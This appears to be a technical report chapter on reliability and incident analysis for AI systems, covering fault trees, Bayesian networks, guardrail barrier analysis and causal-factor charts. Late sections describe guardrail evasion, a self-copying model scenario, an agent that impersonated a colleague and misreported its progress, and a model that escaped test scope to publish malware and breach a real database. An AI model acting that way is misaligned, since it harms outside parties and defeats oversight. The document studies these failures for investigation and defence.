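An analyst can fit one shared condition, such as low sun, into an ordinary fault tree by putting it under an AND gate with the errors it makes more likely. This becomes awkward when several conditions affect several components, especially if the conditions also affect each other. An ordinary tree also ignores the order in which parts fail, and somebody has to revise it whenever a component changes. Engineers can address these problems with Bayesian networks for shared conditions, dynamic fault trees for failure order, and component fault trees for parts that change often.

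### A small tree for each component

A component fault tree gives each part of a system its own small tree, with ports where failures enter and leave. For example, a camera's tree might pass "image blurred" to the detector's tree, which combines it with the detector's own basic events and passes "object missed" to the tracker's tree. If the company retrains the detector, the analyst revises only the detector's tree, as long as the new version fails in the same ways as the old one. If the new version sometimes places objects half a metre too far left, the analyst has to add an outgoing failure to the detector's tree and revise the tracker's tree to include it. An investigator can keep one small tree per model version and use the one for the version that was running on the day of the accident.

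Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, compared component trees with classic ones on two anonymised industrial systems. They found it easier to see where a change belonged in the component trees. In one big tree, people can too easily add a new cause under the top gate and leave it there. Certifying authorities still expect a classic tree, which software can produce by merging the component trees. For the second system, the merged tree was logically identical to the hand-drawn version but hard to follow.

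Copying a component's fault tree is risky with neural networks. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) gives an example with two identical processors and one power supply, in which the analyst draws the processor's tree once and uses it twice, giving each copy its own internal failure event. That is reasonable for processors, which mostly fail separately. But two copies of one network make the same errors when they receive the same image, so an AND gate over the copied trees would count one error as two independent ones. Höfig and colleagues warn against duplicating a component's tree without first checking for common causes.

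*Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees* (Zeller) adds functional insufficiencies to component fault trees, so that they also cover an AI component that fails even though nothing is broken. The published uses are still modest. *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) demonstrated component fault trees on a self-driving toy vehicle. Ansys' help page *Component Fault Trees (CFT)* lists them as a beta feature of a commercial safety tool and warns that the cut-set calculations are "not yet fully qualified".

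### When the order of failures matters

Suppose a car switches to a backup camera when its main camera breaks. The car loses its camera view if the switch breaks before the main camera does, but not if the switch breaks after the changeover. An ordinary AND gate counts both cases as failures. Dynamic fault trees have a priority-AND gate, which counts only failures that occur in a stated order. If both parts fail rarely and at constant rates, using this gate roughly halves the calculated probability of losing the view.

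*BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes the other dynamic gates. A spare gate brings in replacements one after another and fails when none are left. A dependency gate makes one failure cause others with a given probability, and a sequence enforcer allows failures in only one order. To calculate probabilities, the software turns the dynamic parts of the tree into Markov models, which list the states a system can be in and how fast it moves between them. It then replaces each of those parts with a single basic event and analyses the rest as an ordinary tree. On 124 dynamic trees, this was much faster than using a Markov model for the whole tree.

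The Markov calculation requires basic events to occur at constant rates, and Basgöze and colleagues do not model repairs, so a part that has failed stays failed. Neither assumption suits a neural network, since a detector that misses a cyclist in one frame may detect them in the next. Dynamic trees are therefore more useful for the hardware and switching around a network than for the network's own errors.

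After an accident, an investigator may not need rates, because the logs can show which part failed first. But components often have separate clocks, and if these disagree by more than the time between two failures, the logs can show the wrong order.

### Replacing gates with probabilities

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. A fault tree gate is a special case in which the table contains only zeros and ones. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly generalises a fault tree by giving each connection a probability that a fault passes along it. If all these probabilities are 1, the result is an ordinary fault tree.

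The tables also avoid the circular AND gate between an insufficiency and its triggering condition. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* converts a fault tree for two sensors into a network and removes the "insufficiency" events because they do not represent anything separate in the system. Each sensor's table gives how often that sensor misses objects under each condition.

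For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that fog is present 5% of the time and that a detector misses 20% of objects in fog and 0.5% otherwise. The network has one arrow, from fog to the miss. With $F$ for fog and $M$ for a miss, the overall miss rate is

$$P(M) = 0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.005 = 0.01475,$$

or 1.475%. If the detector has missed an object and nobody knows what the weather was, Bayes' rule gives the probability of fog:

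$$P(F \mid M) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.01475} \approx 0.68.$$

The probability that fog caused the miss is slightly lower, about 66%, because the detector would have missed a few of these objects even without fog, as with the cyclists carrying large loads.

Now add a second detector with the same miss rates, and suppose the two err independently once the weather is known. Both miss an object with probability

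$$0.05 \times 0.20^2 + 0.95 \times 0.005^2 \approx 0.00202.$$

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives $0.01475^2 \approx 0.00022$, but the detectors fail together about nine times as often as that (an error correlation of about 0.12). The network has no arrow between the detectors, so their errors are correlated only because both depend on fog. If they also share training data, they will fail together even more often, and the network needs another variable.

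An ordinary fault tree could also represent this example, with separate branches for fog and clear air, but the number of branches grows quickly with the number of conditions.

### Prediction and diagnosis with one network

The same network can predict a miss from the conditions or, after a miss, infer which conditions were likely present. Suppose the car also has a shift detector, a program that raises an alarm when the input looks different from the training data. Assume the alarm depends only on the weather and is raised for 90% of objects in fog and 10% of objects otherwise.

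| What is known | Probability of fog | Probability that the first detector misses the object |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 1.5% |
| Alarm | 32% | 6.8% |
| No alarm | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| The second detector missed the object | 68% | 14% |
| The first detector missed it | 68% | Already happened |
| The first detector missed it, with an alarm | 95% | Already happened |
| The first detector missed it, without an alarm | 19% | Already happened |

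A car could use the first four rows to decide when to slow down, and an investigator could use the last three to decide what to check. If no alarm sounded before the miss, fog is no longer the most likely explanation.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler et al., 2022) points out that engineers normally estimate a fault tree's probabilities at design time and do not update them during operation. Feeding live measurements into a Bayesian network removes this limitation.

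*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) automates the diagnosis. For each fault a robot might have, the method predicts the results of a set of reliability tests if that fault were present, and uses these predictions to update the probability of each fault. The robot can also choose movements that help distinguish the remaining faults. An investigator can likewise choose the next check by finding the one whose result would differ most between the remaining explanations.

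### Two networks tested in simulation

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) built such a network for platooning, in which automated vehicles closely follow a human-driven lead vehicle. A neural network reads traffic signs. A shift detector called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in training images of the sign the neural network reported. The Bayesian network combines SafeML's alarm with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. It gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", which calls for a fallback mode.

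When SafeML raised an alarm and everything else looked normal, the network assigned a probability of 54% to critical failure and 2% to "fully safe". Without SafeML, the network assigned 42% to "fully safe" whenever the vehicle kept to the speed limit it had read, even if it had misread the sign.

The 54% comes from the probability tables in the Bayesian network and is not a measured error rate for the sign reader in such cases. The experiment shows that an alarm can override reassuring readings from the other sensors, as the designers intended. It provides little evidence of how often the alarm is right, because the tests concentrated on misread signs. The published results include four correctly read signs, and SafeML raised an alarm for two of them (although the text describes one of the other two as misread). False alarms may be common, because one photograph usually has a narrower range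 of colours than thousands of pooled training images. The researchers consider a false alarm harmless because the vehicle only falls back to a more cautious mode, but a platoon that keeps doing so loses much of its benefit.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) studied a self-parking car that must avoid hitting pedestrians. They drew a fault tree for a collision that causes injury, then converted it into a Bayesian network by turning each event into a variable and each gate into a probability table. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. In the driving simulator CARLA, a script changed the weather while the network calculated how much confidence to place in the detector. The study shows that the conversion is possible, but it does not show that the numbers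 are right because it does not compare the calculated confidence with the detector's actual errors.

AND gates also need care in the conversion. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe an AND gate as multiplying the probabilities of its inputs, which is correct only if the inputs are independent. In the fog example, multiplying would bring back the ninefold error. The gate's table should instead contain a 1 where both inputs have occurred and a 0 everywhere else, so that the network accounts for shared causes such as fog.

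### Whether an alarm means an error

A shift detector measures how unusual an input looks, but a network may handle unusual inputs well or fail on ordinary ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) reports a test of this on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. A deliberately simple shift detector flagged 19% of the images because their brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges was unusual. The network was wrong on 21.5% of those, hardly more than in a random sample. A monitor that used the network's internal values did better, as the network was wrong on 38% of the images it flagged.

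The researchers also added artificial fog. In the heaviest fog, the shift detector flagged 95% of images, but the network's error rate rose only to 29%. The detector was therefore poor at picking out the images that the network got wrong, even though it detected fog well.

Groß and colleagues make a related distinction between uncertainty and failure. Complete uncertainty means not knowing whether an output is wrong, whereas a failure probability of 100% means it certainly is. Before adding an alarm to a Bayesian network, an analyst should count how often it goes off when the learned component is right and when it is wrong, using inputs like those in actual use. With the runway figures, an alarm would raise the probability of an error only from 20.2% to 21.5%, far less than the invented alarm in the fog example does.

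### Where the probabilities come from

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* recommends that experts draw the arrows but that the probabilities be estimated from data, because experts' probability estimates are prone to bias. However, ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and the dangerous ones are often the rarest, so there may be little data on them.

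Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show in *CUBICS* that even a large collection can provide little data. They trained an object detector on real driving images and measured how many people it found in 10,000 others.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
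| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The detector did badly in fog at dawn or dusk, which the overall figure does not show. But only 22 people appeared in those conditions, so the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, even if each person counts as independent evidence. Several may have appeared in the same image, which would make the range wider. CUBICS records this uncertainty with each estimate so that a figure based on 22 people does not look as reliable as one based on 4,242.

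The recorded conditions can also be wrong. When Herd and colleagues deliberately relabelled some clear-day results as foggy, even a small number of wrong labels made performance in fog look noticeably better. Their method allows for uncertainty about the conditions by dividing each miss according to how likely each condition was. If there is an 80% probability that it was foggy when a miss occurred, the method adds 0.8 of a miss to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear-air count.

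Herd and colleagues consider a single Bayesian network for the whole system too difficult to build and maintain, so CUBICS keeps separate estimates for each component. They have tested it on only one component at a time. It assumes that the error rate within each set of conditions stays constant, so it would miss a gradual decline in performance, or a group of errors with a cause it does not record, such as dark clothing at night.

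### When an arrow is not a cause

Bayes' rule works whichever way the arrows point, so a network can predict well even if some of its arrows do not represent causes. Such a network is adequate for estimating how likely fog was, but it can mislead someone who uses it to choose a remedy.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* gives an example with invented data. Weather affects both the brightness of an image and how often a detector misses objects. The detector misses 5.5% of objects overall but only 4.8% in bright images, so brightening every image looks like an improvement. But bright images mostly come from sunny days, when detection is easier anyway. To find the effect of brightness itself, the analyst keeps the mixture of weather fixed:

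$$0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.105 = 0.0585.$$

The first number in each product is the share of sunny, rainy or snowy weather, and the second is the miss rate for bright images in that weather. Making every image bright would therefore raise the miss rate to about 5.9%. In the paper's own test of a more realistic correction, shifting images towards high brightness raised the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, and shifting them towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%.

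If the network's arrows are correct, an analyst can also see how a condition causes failures. In the paper's two-sensor example, the combined system misses objects 9.6 times as often in dense traffic as in light traffic. Traffic hides objects from the first sensor and impairs the second. Misses would rise by a factor of 1.2 if traffic affected only the first sensor and by a factor of 8.1 if it affected only the second, so engineers should work on the second sensor first.

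Investigators can seldom tell from data alone which way an arrow should point, so those who can rerun the detector should brighten some recorded images and count the misses.

### When the extra work pays off

For a single accident with complete recordings, an ordinary fault tree and a few replays are usually quicker than a Bayesian network, because the investigator already knows the weather and can test its effect on the recorded frames. A network is more useful when important evidence is missing or unreliable, or when an investigator has dozens of similar failures from a fleet of vehicles and wants to know what they have in common. Component fault trees are worth the effort if several model versions were in use over the period, or if different teams are responsible for different parts. Dynamic gates are seldom needed unless the system has backups that take over from one another.

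A Bayesian network can be useful even without accurate probabilities. In the fog example, suppose the detector's miss rate in fog is a guess and could be from 10% to 30%. The probability of fog after a miss then ranges from 51% to 76%. Fog remains the more likely explanation throughout that range, so the investigator should check the weather records first. If a plausible change in a guessed probability would change what to check or repair, it is worth collecting data on that probability before relying on the network.

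## Treating classifiers and guardrails as barriers

A wrong output harms someone only if it gets past every safeguard. In chatbots and AI agents, many safeguards are guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail is often a learned classifier itself, so it can fail in the same ways as the model it checks. A bow-tie diagram maps the safeguards, usually before an accident. After an accident, barrier analysis examines how each one performed.

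### Drawing the bow-tie

In an invented example, a company's AI assistant can read 50,000 customer records and send emails. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) starts with the hazard and calls for its scale and setting to be included. "An assistant with access to 50,000 customer records emails customers" is therefore better than "AI". The top event, at the centre of the bow-tie diagram, is the moment when people lose control of the hazard but can still limit the damage. Here it is "the assistant emails a record to the wrong person".

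The consequences go on the right, each described as the worst credible result if nothing limited it, such as "a fraudster takes out a loan in the customer's name". The threats go on the left, and each must be specific and enough by itself to cause the top event if there were no barriers, such as "a customer asks for somebody else's record". "The filter fails" is not a threat, because a broken filter has no effect until a bad email arrives. Manton and colleagues make the same point about a car whose brakes fail while it is parked in a garage.

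The analyst then places barriers on the lines, in the order they would act. A barrier can have degradation factors, such as "an update changes the filter's threshold", and controls against them, such as "engineers repeat the tests after every update".

People tend to add too many barriers. CCPS / EI reproduce a drilling contractor's bow-tie with 20 barriers before the top event and 32 after it, and warn that such a diagram gives managers a false sense of security. Applying strict criteria usually leaves one to five barriers per threat.

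### Barrier analysis after an accident

DOE (2024), the US Department of Energy's standard on causal analysis, includes a worksheet with four questions: what the barriers were, how each performed, why it failed, and how it affected the incident. In its example, a worker with a jackhammer hit a 13,200-volt cable under a floor. The engineering drawings were preliminary and did not show the cable. Nobody had obtained an excavation permit, because the pipefitters and the planner did not know that indoor work required one. The worker wore no shock protection, because nobody had required it for jackhammering.

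An investigator can also mark each barrier as absent, failed, bypassed or effective. Suppose the assistant has emailed one customer a link to another customer's record.

| Barrier | Status | What the records show | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on which records the assistant can open | Absent | The assistant could open all 50,000 | Engineers gave it full access for a trial and never reduced it |
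| Classifier that blocks personal data | Bypassed | The log has no entry for this email | Engineers connected it to chat replies but not to emails |
| Employee who approves emails | Failed | The employee approved it after four seconds | The screen did not show whose record it was |
| Link that staff can cancel | Effective | Staff cancelled it before anyone opened it | |

Whether the classifier failed or was bypassed affects the remedy. Retraining the classifier would not have stopped this email, because the email never reached it. To tell the two apart, the investigator needs a log of every check, with the classifier's version, score and threshold. If the email is in the log, running the same version on the saved text shows whether the classifier missed it, or flagged it and nothing acted on the flag.

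"Absent" is the easiest status to misuse, because after an accident anyone can think of a safeguard that would have prevented it. A fair test is whether a standard, a risk assessment or common practice called for the safeguard before the accident.

DOE also counts training, supervision and hiring practices as barriers. CCPS / EI do not, because they influence barriers but cannot stop an accident themselves. An investigator needs the longer list, since poor training may be why the employee approved the email, but judging how well a system is protected requires the shorter one. It therefore makes sense to record training as a reason a barrier failed rather than as a barrier.

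### Which safeguards qualify

CCPS / EI require a barrier to be "effective, independent and auditable". It is effective if it can stop the threat completely by itself or, after the top event, greatly reduce the harm. It is independent if neither the threat nor the failure of another barrier on the same line can disable it. It is auditable if people can check that it works. An active barrier also has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. An emergency shutdown valve therefore needs a pressure sensor and a controller to form a complete barrier. Likewise, a classifier that writes warnings to a log is not a barrier unless something reads them and stops the email in time.

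| Safeguard | Effective? | Independent? | Auditable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Yes, for whatever it forbids | Yes, if ordinary software enforces it | Yes | Barrier |
| Human reviewer | With enough time, information and authority | Only if the reviewer also sees what the filters passed | Yes, with planted test cases | Barrier if these conditions hold |
| Output classifier | Only for content it recognises | Often only partly | Yes, with logs and tests | Barrier for the kinds of content on which someone has measured it |
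| Refusal trained into the model | Often, but not reliably | No | Only as a rate | Makes harm less likely |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Often, but not reliably | No | Only as a rate | Makes harm less likely |

The permission limit is the strongest of the five because it doesn't have to recognise anything. If the assistant cannot open a record, it cannot send it, whatever error it makes. The limit resembles what Manton and colleagues call passive hardware, such as a blast wall, which they usually rank highest. They rank barriers made up entirely of human actions lowest. But a permission limit protects only against what it forbids, so an assistant that is allowed to open the current customer's record can still send it to the wrong address.

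Trained refusals are the hardest case. They stop many harmful requests, and developers can measure how often, but the network that refuses also writes the email. If it mistakes one customer for another, that error creates the threat and also prevents a refusal, because the network treats the email as legitimate. An instruction in the system prompt, the text an operator gives the model before the conversation starts, depends on the same network. When the threat is a user's openly harmful request, an analyst could reasonably count the refusal and the instruction together as one barrier, but not as two. It is simpler to leave both off the line and use the rate at which the model attempts something harmful as the frequency of the threat. That rate already reflects the benefit of the refusals, so the calculation includes it only once.

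Counting a classifier and the person who reviews its flags as two barriers is a similar error. They form one barrier, because the classifier detects harmful emails and the reviewer decides whether to release them. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of harmful emails, and the reviewer, who sees only flagged emails, wrongly releases 10% of the harmful ones. Treating them as two barriers gives a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. But the reviewer never sees the emails the classifier missed, so the true rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%, which is 29 times as high.

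### Why a benchmark miss rate is not a probability of failure on demand

Engineers can rate a barrier by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it gives a wrong response when called on in actual use. A guardrail's miss rate on a benchmark measures failures on a fixed list of test inputs, so it is not a probability of failure on demand.

Some users choose their inputs to get past the guardrail. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector whose attackers use 100 failed attempts to design the next one. Treating the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed underestimates the chance that one will. Suppose a filter catches every harmful request of 19 kinds and misses every request of a twentieth kind. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind, it misses 5%. If the twentieth kind grows to 30% of harmful traffic because those requests get through,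 the same filter misses 30%.

Inputs also shift unintentionally, for example when a company launches its product in another country. The first question CCPS / EI suggest for a barrier review is whether the demand on the barriers has changed.

A barrier's effectiveness can also change when developers update it or the model it protects. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports in its title a pattern that makes benchmark figures misleading. In an invented example, a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100. A filter catches 890 of the 900 and 60 of the 100. Its overall miss rate is 5%, but it misses 40% of the requests the model answers, the only ones where it is needed. If developers train the model to refuse more of the easy requests, the 40% miss rate can rise without any change to the filter.

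CCPS / EI describe a colour code for barrier condition in which white means "no data". A guardrail should go back to white after every update, until somebody has tested it again.

### Guardrails on unfamiliar inputs

A guardrail's error rate can be much higher on new prompts than on public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. The drop is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the score on the 145 new prompts is about 26% to 42%. The public prompts may have been in the guardrail's training data, and the new prompts were also harder. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B scored lower overall, but its score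 fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a detector called protectai-v2. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on 200 unseen examples, meaning it caught none of the attacks in the second set. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the second set could also have contained a kind of request the detector was never meant to flag. In either case, the benchmark score did not predict the detector's performance on the second set.

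A narrow task may make the problem smaller. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) tested a classifier for messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. On 500 real messages that the researchers had altered, it missed 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.1% of harmless messages. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless message, fell from 0.94 on its original test data to 0.89 on the altered messages. Real attackers' messages could be even less like the training data.

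False-alarm rates vary just as widely. On one set of harmless legal material in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 2 flagged everything, Llama Guard 4 flagged 87.5%, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged 15% and the original Llama Guard flagged nothing. The published rates are consistent with a set of only 40 items, so small differences mean little. A rate of zero doesn't by itself show that a filter is good, because a filter that never flags anything also has no false alarms. *SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails for language models, finds that guardrails that consider the whole conversation tend to raise fewer false alarms than those that check one message at a time.

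### Two filters and 1,000 harmful requests

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and has two filters that each miss 5%. One filter alone lets 50 through. If the filters err independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the requests, or 2.5 a day. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they learned from similar examples, they both miss

$$0.05^2 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.02625,$$

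or about 26 a day. The second filter then roughly halves the number of harmful requests that get through, whereas the independent calculation promises a twentyfold reduction.

*Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* warns that management and safety culture can also link barriers that analysts normally consider independent. For example, a manager tired of complaints about blocked customers may loosen both filters at once.

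The benefit of a second filter has to be weighed against those complaints. Suppose the service also receives a million harmless requests a day, and each filter wrongly flags 1% of them. One filter blocks 10,000 harmless requests. Two filters block 14,950 if the service blocks whatever either one flags and their false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5. The second filter stops about 24 more harmful requests a day and blocks 4,950 more harmless ones, or about 208 for each additional harmful request stopped.

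| Rule | Harmful requests let through per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 50 | 10,000 |
| Block if either filter flags the request | 26 | 14,950 |
| Block only if both flag it | 74 | 5,050 |

Flagged requests could be sent to people instead of blocked, but the second rule flags nearly 16,000 a day. At one minute each, checking them would take 33 people working eight hours. Only 6% of the requests would be harmful, so the reviewers could easily get used to approving everything.

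### Barriers that depend on conditions

A single failure probability poorly describes a barrier that works well in some conditions and badly in others. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed probabilities in a bow-tie with functions of current conditions. In its main example, a simulated car has to avoid pedestrians and other vehicles. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car. Its chance of success depends on whether any of three cameras is blurred or obstructed, and on the output of a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. The second barrier is radar-based automatic emergency braking, which works less well in heavy rain and not at all if the radar fails.

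If $R(t \mid s)$ is how often a threat occurs in conditions $s$, and $P(b_i \mid s)$ is the chance that barrier $i$ stops it, the rate of collisions is

$$R(c \mid s) = R(t \mid s)\,\prod_i \big(1 - P(b_i \mid s)\big).$$

In an invented example, the first barrier stops 90% of threats in clear weather and 60% in heavy rain. The second stops 95% of the remaining threats in clear weather and 70% in heavy rain. Collisions then result from 0.5% of threats in clear weather and 12% in heavy rain, which is 24 times the clear-weather rate.

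Hartsell and colleagues estimated how well the network avoided other vehicles from 300 simulated scenarios in which a vehicle in the car's path was the only threat. They compared the predictions with 608 further runs. The changing estimates fitted the collisions better than a constant rate did, even though the researchers had set the constant afterwards to match the true average. The method overestimated the danger when it predicted more than one collision a minute. The simulated car crashed about 0.83 times a minute, so the results show little about a car that rarely crashes. The researchers acknowledge that random simulation would seldom produce the failures of a more refined system.

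The formula assumes that barriers fail independently once the conditions are known. This is plausible for a camera network and a radar brake, but much less so for two text filters. When the conditions are unknown, the published equations average the barriers before the top event over all conditions, do the same for the barriers after it, and multiply the results. If fog weakens barriers on both sides, this repeats the mistake of multiplying the two detectors' overall miss rates, which made joint failures look nine times rarer than they were. Analysts should multiply within each condition first and then average.

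The same idea would suit a guardrail. Its owner could record separate miss rates for each language, topic and conversation length, and an investigator could then use the rate that matches the conditions of the accident.

### Bow-ties at AI companies

Koessler and Schuett recommended bow-ties to companies developing the most advanced AI, partly because the method is simple and focuses on controls. In one of their examples, the central event is a model copying itself during or just after training. Preventive controls include cutting the system off from networks and requiring several people to approve access, while reactive controls include automatic detection of copies and a response plan. They caution that a bow-tie may only record what people already know, and that some diagrams need protection because they would help an attacker.

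Touzet and colleagues also include bow-ties in their review of risk modelling. Their example, in which people lose control of a powerful AI agent, has three preventive barriers: red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), limits on computing power, and tools for interpreting the model. Only the limit on computing power comes close to meeting the process industry's criteria for a barrier. Red teaming is a test, and an interpretability tool can at most detect a problem. The example is a brief illustration, but a company that copied it would overestimate how well it was protected.

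Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, used bow-ties to interview 35 developers of AI agents at IBM, who came from different product teams. In sessions of about an hour, each developer filled in a bow-tie for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The controls they named included these:

| Control | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 |
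| Checks on the agent's work, often by another model | 14 |
| Traces, notices or sources that users can inspect | 13 |
| Filtering of data going in or out | 11 |
| Access limits on data and tools | 9 |
| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools, or reversible actions | 8 |
| Human approval or revision of the agent's actions | 7 |
| Time limits on actions | 3 |

More developers named checks on the agent's work than named access limits, although access limits meet the barrier criteria more easily. The counts are only a rough guide, because each developer discussed one risk and may have used controls they did not mention. They all worked for one company and had experience reducing such risks, so developers elsewhere may have fewer controls.

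Seventeen developers worried that the controls were themselves inconsistent, often because they relied on language models. One said that adding such a check meant "introducing another point of failure". Thirteen said that mature controls did not exist yet, and ten had trouble assessing the risks, for example because they had too few realistic test cases. Some safeguards were unavailable for particular agents because some actions cannot be undone and some tools have no backup. Twenty-two developers mentioned the extra engineering work as a drawback, and twelve said that controls could make the agent perform worse.

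Several developers wrote their agents' limits as instructions in a prompt, and one said these were "not really constraints". Another described an agent that could access a confidential sales database and Google Search but was never supposed to use the two together. That rule is a barrier if ordinary software enforces it, and the software does not need to recognise confidential text to do so. A prompt instruction alone only makes a leak less likely.

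## Charting the failure of an agent that takes many steps

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. After reading its task, it calls a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes repeating these steps thousands of times. Barrier analysis shows which safeguards a harmful action got past, but not why the agent attempted it. To learn why, investigators need the order of events and the conditions behind each one, which a causal-factor chart records.

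### From a log to a chart

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, and then start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. There was no server running when the run ended.

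The log has 201 events, but a chart needs only a handful. An investigator can build one like this:

1. Write the final event at the right-hand end, here "the run ended with no server".
2. Work back through the log. Keep each action or tool result that a later step used, that changed something outside the agent, or that contradicted what the agent had written.
3. Under each event, list its conditions, such as the agent's instructions, its permissions, and what was in its input at that moment.
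4. Mark each link as observed, tested or conjectured.

Only two of this agent's actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside it. The renaming required administrator rights. The long wait happened only because the message went to the wrong person and nobody checked the recipient. Two later observations showed the mistake, but the agent did not respond to either.

The chart usually has to start early in the run. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, and the error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough, because Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the runs.

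### Which records to keep

Ezell and colleagues sort the necessary records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Some of them are easy to overlook:

- **The model's exact input at each step.** When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can read, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary. An investigator who has the full log but not the summaries may assume that the model had information it had lost.
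- **The state of each tool before and after use.** Screenshots from a browser may not show, for example, that someone accepted a data policy in an earlier session.
- **Logs from the harness, the ordinary software that runs the loop.** In 26 of 58 runs of one system, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had crashed the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those runs, human annotators had blamed a different agent.
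- **Decisions by people.** Sidhu and colleagues add records of approvals, assumptions about risk and changes to safeguards.

Records may be deleted before anyone discovers a failure. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that it stored nothing for some customers under their agreements. Anthropic found one of the intrusions described below about seven months after it happened.

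### Charting an intrusion during a security test

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In September, it added a fourth incident and revised its explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

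Ezell and colleagues' framework helps to sort the conditions into three categories. System factors are in place before the agent starts a task. They are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code around the model). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, decide well or carry out an action. Ezell and colleagues stress that this category describes visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

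The chart below covers the most serious case, a run of 1,881 actions by Claude Mythos 5.

| When | Event | Conditions behind it | Type of factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Anthropic chose a version trained without certain tasks that reward accepting failure | Staff found this version more usable | System |
| Before the run | The prompt ruled out internet access but set no limits on where to search | Nobody had listed the systems that were in scope | Contextual (task) |
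| Before the run | The internet connection stayed open | Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, and nobody checked every access path | Contextual (tools) |
| Action 30 | The model reached the real internet | Nobody was monitoring the log live | Contextual (tools) |
| Actions 60–69 | It chose a plan that involved publishing malicious software | The task was to attack a company | Cognitive (decision) |
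| Actions 81–82 | Its reasoning noted signs of the real internet, then dismissed them | The prompt had said there was no access, and the model had already committed to its plan | Cognitive (understanding) |
| Around action 1,400 | It published the software, which 15 outside systems installed | Anthropic had left its usual cyber safeguards off for the test | System (scaffolding) |
| Actions 1,456–1,560 | It entered a real company's database | One of the 15 systems had leaked its credentials | Contextual (information) |
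| Action 1,881 | The session timed out | No person or monitor had intervened | System (scaffolding) |

The first row starts long before the log does and is the least certain. Anthropic found no single root cause in training, but it compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more of the omitted tasks. On a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. The tasks therefore probably matter, but the comparison does not show that they would have prevented this intrusion.

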